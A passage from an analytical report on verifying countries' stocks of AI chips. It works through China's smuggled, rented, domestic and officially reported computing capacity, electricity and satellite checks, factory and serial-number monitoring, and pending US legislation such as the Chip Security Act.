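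Companies can also lose track of chips less deliberately. In December 2026 the operator DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix after the US blacklisting, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Any Speedmatrix servers in DayOne's buildings presumably now have to move or change owners. Nvidia's catalogue of 86,000 GPUs would then list the wrong location for some of them, even if every one was in place when Nvidia counted it.

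Chips can also move separately from servers. Grunewald and Fist found Chinese-built servers with banned Nvidia chips on sale, which suggests that smugglers bring in cards or modules and Chinese companies build them into servers. A register of server serial numbers would miss these chips. Repair shops can also move working cards from a broken server into another, so an owner could truthfully report the server as scrapped while its chips were still running elsewhere. Records need to identify each accelerator separately, and a repairer who replaces one should record what happened to the old one.

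Repair also affects how long smuggled chips last. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that nobody knows how well other engineers can fix them. At the annual failure rates of 4 to 9 percent discussed earlier, a stock of 660,000 H100e would lose 26,000 to 59,000 in a year if no one could repair them. Good independent repair shops would prevent much of that loss.

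CNAS proposed that BIS require notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Honest companies would keep the records current, and an unreported sale would itself be a violation. Smugglers would not comply, but an inspector could ask a company like Megaspeed to show either the chip or the notice of its sale.

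## Checking a national total against demand, electricity and official figures

Smuggled chips are one part of a national total. ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate of China's total was 2.8 million H100e, about 14 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates designers had sold worldwide.

| Source of computing power | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
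| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal purchases, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose accounts show roughly what they sold to China. Almost half of the legally purchased computing power comes from 1.5 million H20s. Huawei accounts for 77 percent of the computing power from domestic chips. Nine smaller Chinese designers sold about 1.2 million chips, almost as many as Huawei, but these add only 204,000 H100e based on their rated speeds.

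ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total. The low ends of the four intervals add up to 1.75 million and the high ends to 4.8 million, so it seems to have added the ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were too high or too low together. If their errors are independent, the interval is roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Some errors may even offset each other, since a company that can rent Blackwells in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them.

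### Chips held in China and chips rented abroad

Only the first three rows, about 1.8 million H100e, are chips inside China. The rented chips are in other countries' data centres, and a verifier should look for them in the declarations of those countries or of the companies that own the chips. If a verifier subtracted a complete and honest Chinese declaration from 2.8 million, a million H100e that were never in China would wrongly appear to be missing.

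The rented part is also the least certain in absolute terms. ChinaTalk simulated it from ranges for known projects, the largest being a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives chip counts for two deals. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. The two deals total about 43,000 H100e, or 4 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate.

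Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk says that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably prevents such runs, but this seems wrong because the engineers can be far away as long as the chips have fast connections to each other.

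The November 2026 rule that tightened chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries also covers rentals (BIS, 2026), and could produce better records of them. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check their customers. But the records will probably cover new chips better than old ones, and the rule gives Chinese renters a new reason to hide behind intermediaries.

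### The demand-side estimate

ChinaTalk published a second estimate the day after the first. Its author started from the computing that Chinese AI services and laboratories need, and the two authors compared results only after finishing. The second estimate also came to about 2.8 million H100e.

For inference, the author added up chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses, and estimated that they keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest item is 50,000 H100e for businesses that send requests to AI models from their own software. The author assumed that Chinese businesses do 40 percent as much of this as American ones, and estimated the American figure partly from what OpenAI has disclosed about its largest customers. Surveillance, military and industrial uses account for another 45,000 H100e, the figure the author trusts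 least. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e in total.

For training, the estimate starts with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. The author raised this by half, suspecting that Chinese laboratories underreport, and used it to estimate what 20 laboratories and state bodies would need for many runs a year. With video, image and self-driving models, the total is 298 million H100e-hours a year. The rest is division:

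Inference chips: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000

Training chips: 298 million hours ÷ 2,336 hours per chip = 128,000

Minimum installed: 431,000 + 128,000 = about 558,000

Whole stock: 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

The 55 percent is how busy the inference chips are. The 2,336 hours come from assuming that training clusters run four months a year at 80 percent of capacity. The 20 percent is the author's central guess for the share of chips China has bought that are operating at a given moment. The estimate would be 1.9 million H100e at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent. Lowering the guess from 20 to 19 percent adds about 150,000 H100e.

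The last step also seems to be wrong, because it counts much of the idleness twice. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, since the author divided by 55 percent to allow for them, and the last step divides again by the share of chips in operation. On average, 271,000 H100e are busy at any moment: 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year). If that is 20 percent of the stock, the stock is 1.4 million, half the published answer. The published answer would be right if the 20 percent meant the share of chips in service at all. But then four out of five chips would be in boxes, in transit or in reserve, which is hard to believe of a stock that China built up over five years.

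So the agreement between the two totals is weak confirmation. The demand-side author chose 20 percent as the middle of a wide range, and any choice from about 12 to 30 percent would have put the result inside the supply-side interval. The two totals may also measure different things, since the supply-side figure includes a million rented H100e, while the demand-side author describes the result as China's stock of chips. ChinaTalk claims only to be right within an order of magnitude, and the demand-side author accepts that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

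A demand estimate is more useful as a minimum. If the workload figures are right, China needs the equivalent of at least 271,000 H100s even with none idle, so a much lower declared total, including rented chips, would be false. The method can't give a maximum, because a secret project has no public users to count. Estimates also get harder to use as demand grows. With fivefold growth in inference during 2026, the same formula gives 11 million H100 equivalents, far more than China could have obtained in a year, so operators would more likely have met the growth by using idle chips.

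Trained models can also contain evidence about the chips they were trained on. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwells. The patterns don't show how many chips the developers used, or whether they smuggled the chips or rented them legally abroad.

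### China's official figures

The Chinese government publishes its own total for what it calls intelligent computing capacity. The latest figure is 2,185 EFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) at the end of June 2026, based on 16-bit arithmetic, or FP16 (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2026). It comes from a July press conference by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Digital China Summit (2026).

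An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit rate. Most of the other accelerators in China also run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so dividing the official figure by 989 trillion converts it fairly to H100e.

| Date | Official capacity (EFLOPS) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 760,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
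| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |

The March 2025 figure comes from Digital China Summit (2025), and the June 2025 figure from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) attributes the December figure to the National Data Administration, a separate agency. The March 2026 figure comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

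The conversion assumes that operators reported ordinary peak speeds. Chip makers also advertise a doubled rate for calculations that skip zeros, and if every operator had used that rate, the H100e figures would be half as large. It also isn't clear which machines the government counts. If it includes workstation cards or old chips that ChinaTalk left out, the official total would be larger than a count of modern accelerators.

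The ministry probably counted computing power differently before 2025. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the ministry's figure for the end of 2024 as 90 EFLOPS, an eighth of the figure for three months later, and China can't have added that much in one quarter. The ministry's total for all computing, including ordinary servers, also rose more than sevenfold, from 280 EFLOPS to about 2,100. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic could explain most of the jump, since accelerators are many times faster at 16 bits. Gu (2025) reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had already counted 725 EFLOPS for 2024, close to the ministry's new figure. The series looks consistent from mid-2025, because the 177 percent growth that the government reported for the year to June 2026 matches the rise from 788 to 2,185 EFLOPS.

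The official figure for the end of 2025, 1.6 million H100e, is about 12 percent below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. It is a better check than the demand estimate, since at least some of the data presumably come from the operators of the machines. But it can't confirm ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's legal and domestic chips come to about 1.4 million, and the rest of the official total could be machines that ChinaTalk didn't count, smuggled chips, or both.

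The growth rate is harder to explain. Official capacity rose by about 810,000 H100e in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei supplied 530,000 and smuggling 480,000 over the whole year, and half of that total is 505,000. Adding every chip that the nine smaller Chinese designers had ever sold would raise this to only about 710,000. Operators may have switched on chips that they bought earlier, or the National Data Administration may count more sites than the ministry does. If neither explains the gap, Epoch AI's supply estimates are too low.

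Even the Chinese government couldn't monitor all this capacity in real time. At the end of 2025, its national platform could monitor 857 EFLOPS, or 54 percent of the official total, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). The rest was equivalent to about 740,000 H100s. By April 2026, the platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS (CGTN, 2026), leaving out about 27 percent of the March total. A declaration made in good faith could therefore omit chips that the government had trouble tracking.

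### The electricity check

Chips in use draw power, so an analyst can calculate how much a suspected stock would need and compare that with the power available:

power = chips × power per chip × overhead

Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip including the processors, fans and networking in the server. Cooling and other building loads come on top. Huanqiu gives the average ratio of total power to computing power in Chinese data centres as 1.42. If Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100e were all H100s, they would need:

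660,000 × 1.28 kW × 1.42 = 1.2 gigawatts

That is the output of a large nuclear reactor, but it is small compared with China's electricity use. Running at full power all year, the chips would use 10.5 terawatt-hours. China Information News (2026) reports that the country used 10,368 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the chips would account for 0.1 percent of that. The service sector's use alone grew by about 150 terawatt-hours that year.

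China's data-centre capacity is so large that it rules out almost no estimate of the country's hidden chip stock. China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025. A standard rack in Chinese statistics is 2.5 kilowatts, so together they provide about 34 gigawatts for computing equipment. The smuggled chips would need 0.84 gigawatts of that before cooling, or 2.5 percent. The same calculation could rule out a large hidden stock in a country with a small grid and few data centres.

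The calculation needs the number of chips of each model, because power use per H100e differs between models. The same 660,000 H100e in B200s would draw only about 0.7 gigawatts. China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e but would draw about 2 gigawatts, assuming about 400 watts per chip and servers like the H100's.

Electricity is better evidence about a single site than about a national total. If an owner declares 10,000 H100s in a building and the meter shows 40 megawatts, more than twice what those chips could use, an inspector can ask what is using the rest. But the host government controls the meter readings, and a site with its own generators may not appear in grid data. Low consumption is weak evidence that a country has few chips, because chips draw much less power when idle and none in storage.

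Satellite images can show when a large data centre was built, how much cooling equipment it has and whether a new substation serves it. An analyst can estimate the most power the site could use from its cooling equipment. The images don't show whether the racks inside hold accelerators or ordinary servers, and they are least useful for the small, scattered sites that worried Scher and Thiergart. At 5,000 chips per site, the 660,000 chips would fill 132 sites of about 9 megawatts each. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) counts 284 operating data centres in that one province.

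China's declared chips may be widely scattered too. According to Xinhua's summary of the National Data Administration's report, the country has 42 clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators. If each had only 10,000, together they would hold 420,000 chips, less than a tenth of the 4.4 million that China had bought legally or made. Some clusters are surely much larger, but an imagery search limited to the biggest sites could still miss most of the country's accelerators.

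### The H200s in Hong Kong

In late 2026, one of the largest known stocks of AI chips was drawing no power. The United States had begun reviewing H200 exports to China case by case in January. Grunewald expected these sales to be China's largest source of computing power in 2026, and IFP estimated that they could reach a million chips, which would have exceeded Huawei's entire output for the year. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the American conditions, including a 25 percent tariff and a cap at half the volume American customers received.

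Beijing's import controls turned out to be the tighter limit. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in the first deliveries in August but required companies to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If all ten buyers that Washington had approved received that many, the total would be only 100,000.

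Nvidia then stopped shipping to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to sell more. At $30,000 a chip, those sales covered at most 80,000 H200s. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would have cost about $18 billion, so Nvidia must have sold most of them in other quarters or still owned them. It reportedly held 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and these may largely be the same chips. An analyst who added the Hong Kong stock to Nvidia's end-2025 inventory could count up to 600,000 H100e twice.

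It is also unclear which country to assign them to. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Beijing, however, hasn't admitted the chips to the mainland. Including them would raise ChinaTalk's 1.8 million by a third. A verifier should list them separately, because Beijing could put them to use by granting import permits.

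CNA reports that by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. This suggests that smugglers were supplying much less than Chinese companies wanted, but we can't tell from the price how much less.

Buyers have also turned to weaker chips that they can import legally. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. One source said Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of the quantities requested, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for these three companies. ChinaTalk's total doesn't include these cards. Nvidia's workstation cards normally use graphics memory instead of HBM and don't need CoWoS packaging, so a ceiling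 based on HBM or CoWoS supply would also miss them.

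## Monitoring production to tighten the bound

Analysts estimate chip production from revenue and prices because chipmakers keep their production counts secret. A verifier who could see those counts would make much smaller errors, but no treaty gives anyone that access today. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how such access could work, using methods from nuclear inspections. Baker presents the scheme as evidence that verification is feasible, not as a policy recommendation. Each state would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of its advanced AI chips to an international body, along with the machines that make them.

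### Counts inside the factories

Monitoring would first remove the need to assume a wafer price. A foundry tracks every batch of wafers through its plant, so it could report each month how many wafers it started and finished. To catch underreporting, Baker proposes instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supplies, and checks on the plant's purchases. A foundry that bought 70,000 blank wafers a month and reported starting 60,000 would have to account for the other 10,000.

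Yields need closer attention, because a manufacturer can hide good parts by calling them scrap. At 14 packages per wafer, the 645,000 CoWoS wafers of 2025 had room for about 9 million B200s. If a manufacturer reported a packaging yield of 79 percent when the true yield was 80 percent, it could hide 90,000 working chips, or about 230,000 H100e. Inspectors would have to count the rejects too, and watch the manufacturer destroy them.

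For memory, a count of stacks by type and customer would replace the conversion from dollars to gigabytes, which became unreliable when prices jumped in 2026. It would also have revealed Samsung's rush of shipments to China in December 2024, which hardly stood out in the dollar figures.

If a verifier could have only one of these counts, it should probably be finished packages, because using that count requires no estimate of price, yield or dies per wafer. The count would have to cover ordinary packaging lines as well as CoWoS, or it would miss workstation cards. The verifier could then check it against the other records. For example, the number of HBM stacks that SK Hynix ships to TSMC should match the number that TSMC receives, and falsifying both records would take two companies in two countries. Matching records would prove less in China, where the foundry, the memory maker and the chip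 designer all answer to one government.

Baker also suggests permanently monitoring factory exits, as American and Soviet inspectors did at a few missile plants. Chips are much easier to carry out than missiles. At 60 dies per wafer and a 60 percent yield, the dies for 100,000 H100s come from about 2,800 wafers, which would fit in one truck. The United States and Russia left exit monitoring out of New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

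### Serial numbers, transfers and destruction

Once chips leave the factory, a verifier needs a register that links each chip's serial number to its first buyer. Export licences can't replace the register because they record permission, not delivery. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped.

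Baker and colleagues propose checking the chain of custody by verifying the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. Manufacturers would have to give chips identifiers that are hard to fake, and states would have to admit inspectors wherever the chips are. Owners of small quantities might be exempt.

The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose M chips are missing from a register of N, and inspectors want a probability p of finding at least one of them. For a single round of inspections, Baker's formula gives the number to check:

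n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

If 100,000 chips are missing from a register of 20 million, a 90 percent chance requires:

n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.995) = about 460 chips

For 10,000 missing chips, the sample rises to about 4,600. Sampling is far more sensitive than subtracting declared chips from estimated production, but it can't detect chips that the factory never registered, so the verifier still needs the factory counts.

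Innocent mistakes would also complicate the results. If unreported sales had made 2 percent of the records wrong, the 460 chips would include about nine with such errors and only two or three from the hidden cluster, and inspectors would have to trace them all. An owner could also claim that the chosen chips had just left for another site. To prevent this, Baker suggests requiring data centres and warehouses to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on.

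Owners would have to report every transfer of chips and prove that any chips reported as destroyed really were. Baker suggests having inspectors watch the destruction, with cameras as a backup. Owners could instead store retired chips until they are obsolete, but that could take a long time if better algorithms keep old chips useful.

### The gain from better counts

The earlier example had 20 million H100e, a 5 percent production error and a 2 percent declaration error, which gave a combined standard error of 1.08 million. If factory counts reduced the production error to 1 percent, the combined error would be:

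√(200,000² + 400,000²) = about 450,000

The smallest undeclared stock the verifier would catch 95 percent of the time falls from 3.5 million H100e to about 1.5 million. Most of the remaining error comes from the declarations, so a better register would reduce it more than better factory counts would. With a declaration error of 0.5 percent, the combined error is 224,000 H100e and this minimum detectable stock is about 740,000 H100e.

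The table shows the chance of an alarm in each case, with the same 5 percent false-alarm rate as before.

| H100e actually missing | Production error 5%, declarations 2% | Production error 1%, declarations 2% | Production error 1%, declarations 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| 300,000 | 9% | 16% | 38% |
| 1 million | 24% | 72% | Over 99% |
| 1.6 million | 44% | 97% | Over 99% |

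Better counts would therefore expose smuggling or secret production on a very large scale, but would still usually miss one cluster of 100,000 H100s.

Some agreements would require detecting much smaller clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. It was published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. At half its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in 12 days and 100,000 in under three hours. Production counts aren't precise enough to show that 1,000 chips are missing.

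The MIRI draft supplements counting with monitoring and a limit on unmonitored chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would track new chips from the factory and locate existing ones through mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring and inspections. States would have to ban concentrations of more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips at monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit, so a single exempt site poses little risk.

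### Undeclared factories

All these counts assume that the verifier knows where the factories are. Nuclear inspectors once made a similar assumption. The IAEA designed its standard safeguards, in use since the early 1970s, to check the nuclear material that states declared. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of this material from a declared site under those safeguards. But the IAEA failed to notice secret facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built while under these safeguards.

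After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon, governments agreed to stronger rules called Additional Protocols, which give inspectors access to many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. The protocols have had no known major failure, but Baker calls them nearly untested against secret weapons work. Inspectors have also depended on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. In three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated sites that proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities, it began mainly because of these agencies' tips.

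A secret chip plant could be small. At Grunewald's yields for the Ascend 910C, making 100,000 H100e a year would take about 880 wafers a month, or 1.5 percent of the 60,000 that Grunewald assumes SMIC can process. Under-reporting a declared factory's output would be much easier than building a secret factory, until inspectors began to monitor the declared one.

A secret plant using TSMC's 5 nm or 3 nm process would be very hard to run. These processes need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it ships a few dozen a year, so a verifier could ask where each one went. The plant would also need specialised chemicals, spare parts and experienced engineers, and any of the engineers might reveal it. Baker proposes monitoring suppliers' sales for unexplained purchases, looking for construction with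 satellites, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice.

This argument is weaker for SMIC's 7 nm process, which uses older deep ultraviolet machines. Many more of these exist, and their owners can move them. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes the MATCH Act, a proposed US law that would restrict sales of such equipment to China. The law's supporters fear that Chinese companies will buy machines for older factories and later use them in advanced ones. If they do, sales records would show where a machine first went but not where it is now. Machines made in China would be even harder to trace, because a foreign verifier would need Beijing's cooperation to see the sales records.

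Even older processes can make useful AI chips. Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip made on a 12 nm process, does 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's rate. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 790,000 V100s, and the chips would use roughly 3.4 times as much electricity. At 36 working dies per wafer, making them would take only about 1,800 wafers a month for a year. Memory, power and the difficulty of linking so many chips would probably limit such a project more than wafer production would. A verifier who watched only EUV machines would miss the project, because a 12 nm process doesn't use them.

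### The foundry rule and the Chip Security Act

The US Commerce Department's foundry due-diligence rule, issued in January 2025 after front companies had obtained TSMC dies for Huawei, already requires foundries to check who is ordering AI chips. Foundries must presume that a logic die made on a 16 or 14 nm process, or a newer one, is for a restricted AI chip. They can overcome the presumption if the designer has approved status, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). For some designers, foundries must also report their sales to Commerce.

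The rule addresses an error that would remain even with a perfect wafer count, since TSMC could count Huawei's dies correctly without knowing who the real customer was. But it doesn't require foundries to report total output or yields, and it gives regulators little control over SMIC's production for Huawei.

No US law yet requires exported chips to report their location. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bipartisan House bill, might lead to such a requirement. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

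The version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would require Commerce to write rules within a year for reporting unapproved movements and changes of end user, which would help to keep a register current. Supporters quoted by the committee described the act as implementing location verification, but the approved text is looser. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that it doesn't force companies to install tracking technology or remote shut-off, and that it allows Commerce to waive some requirements.

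Commerce would also have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exports, but periodic on-site audits could satisfy this. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so owners could prepare for an inspection. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the dummy servers allegedly staged in the Supermicro case support the point.

The strictest option is for a chip to reply to signals, or pings, from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is at most 150 km from the server. Pings can't identify the building the chip is in, and they can't locate chips that are in storage or were never registered.

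The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use software that can report chip locations for US government audits. This is a company policy, and it doesn't cover every buyer.

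The defence bill is also set to include the MATCH Act. Eastland reports that negotiators softened its ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so companies like ASML would instead need US permission. Allowing some servicing could help a verifier, because engineers who visit a machine know where it is.

*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from cases they expose. After the Senate passed it, the bill still needed House approval.

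### Objections to monitoring

Chip makers would object that yields and customer orders are commercial secrets. A verifier who counts finished packages and destroyed rejects doesn't need to know why any of them failed, and the manufacturer could hide its designs. Baker notes that states have agreed to disclose more sensitive information, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But counting rejects would still reveal a foundry's yield, and the foundry would worry about revealing a customer's order volumes to that customer's competitors.

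Cost seems a smaller obstacle. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. Baker assumes that inspectors can check a chip factory's output without stopping production, and warns that the cost could be much higher if they can't.

A producing state could also refuse monitoring. Suppose factories making 95 percent of the world's computing power are counted to within 1 percent, while outsiders estimate the refusing state's 5 percent to within 20 percent. If the errors are independent, the world total has an error of 1.4 percent, and slightly more than half of the variance comes from the refusing state. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. The MIRI draft proposes sanctions and controls on chipmaking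 equipment. Those measures might work against a small producer, but the draft depends on both the United States and China taking part.

Chips sold before monitoring began are a more lasting problem. If the world holds 20 million H100e when monitoring starts, with a 5 percent error, that uncertainty of 1 million remains however accurately factories count new chips. After they have made another 20 million with a 1 percent error, the total error is:

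√(1 million² + 200,000²) = 1.02 million

The thresholds calculated above therefore apply only if the verifier also gets a good count of the old chips. Nvidia and other designers could help by opening their past shipping records, which would replace the estimate based on revenue. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps confirm the owners and locations of many existing chips, but shipping records wouldn't show where every resold chip had gone.

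Finally, a developer could train a model on many small groups of chips. Under the MIRI draft's limit, 63 sites with 16 H100s each would hold about 1,000 chips and cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. Slow connections between the sites would delay training, but the developer might accept the delay. The training would still violate the draft's limit on operations, but inspectors who visited only large sites wouldn't find it.

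Consumer devices would be harder to control, because nobody could realistically track every gaming computer. Baker and colleagues concede that training across thousands of such devices would undermine methods for monitoring AI chips. They think whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could still expose it, since a network that large would probably need many accomplices. But they expect AI to automate more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could reveal a violation.
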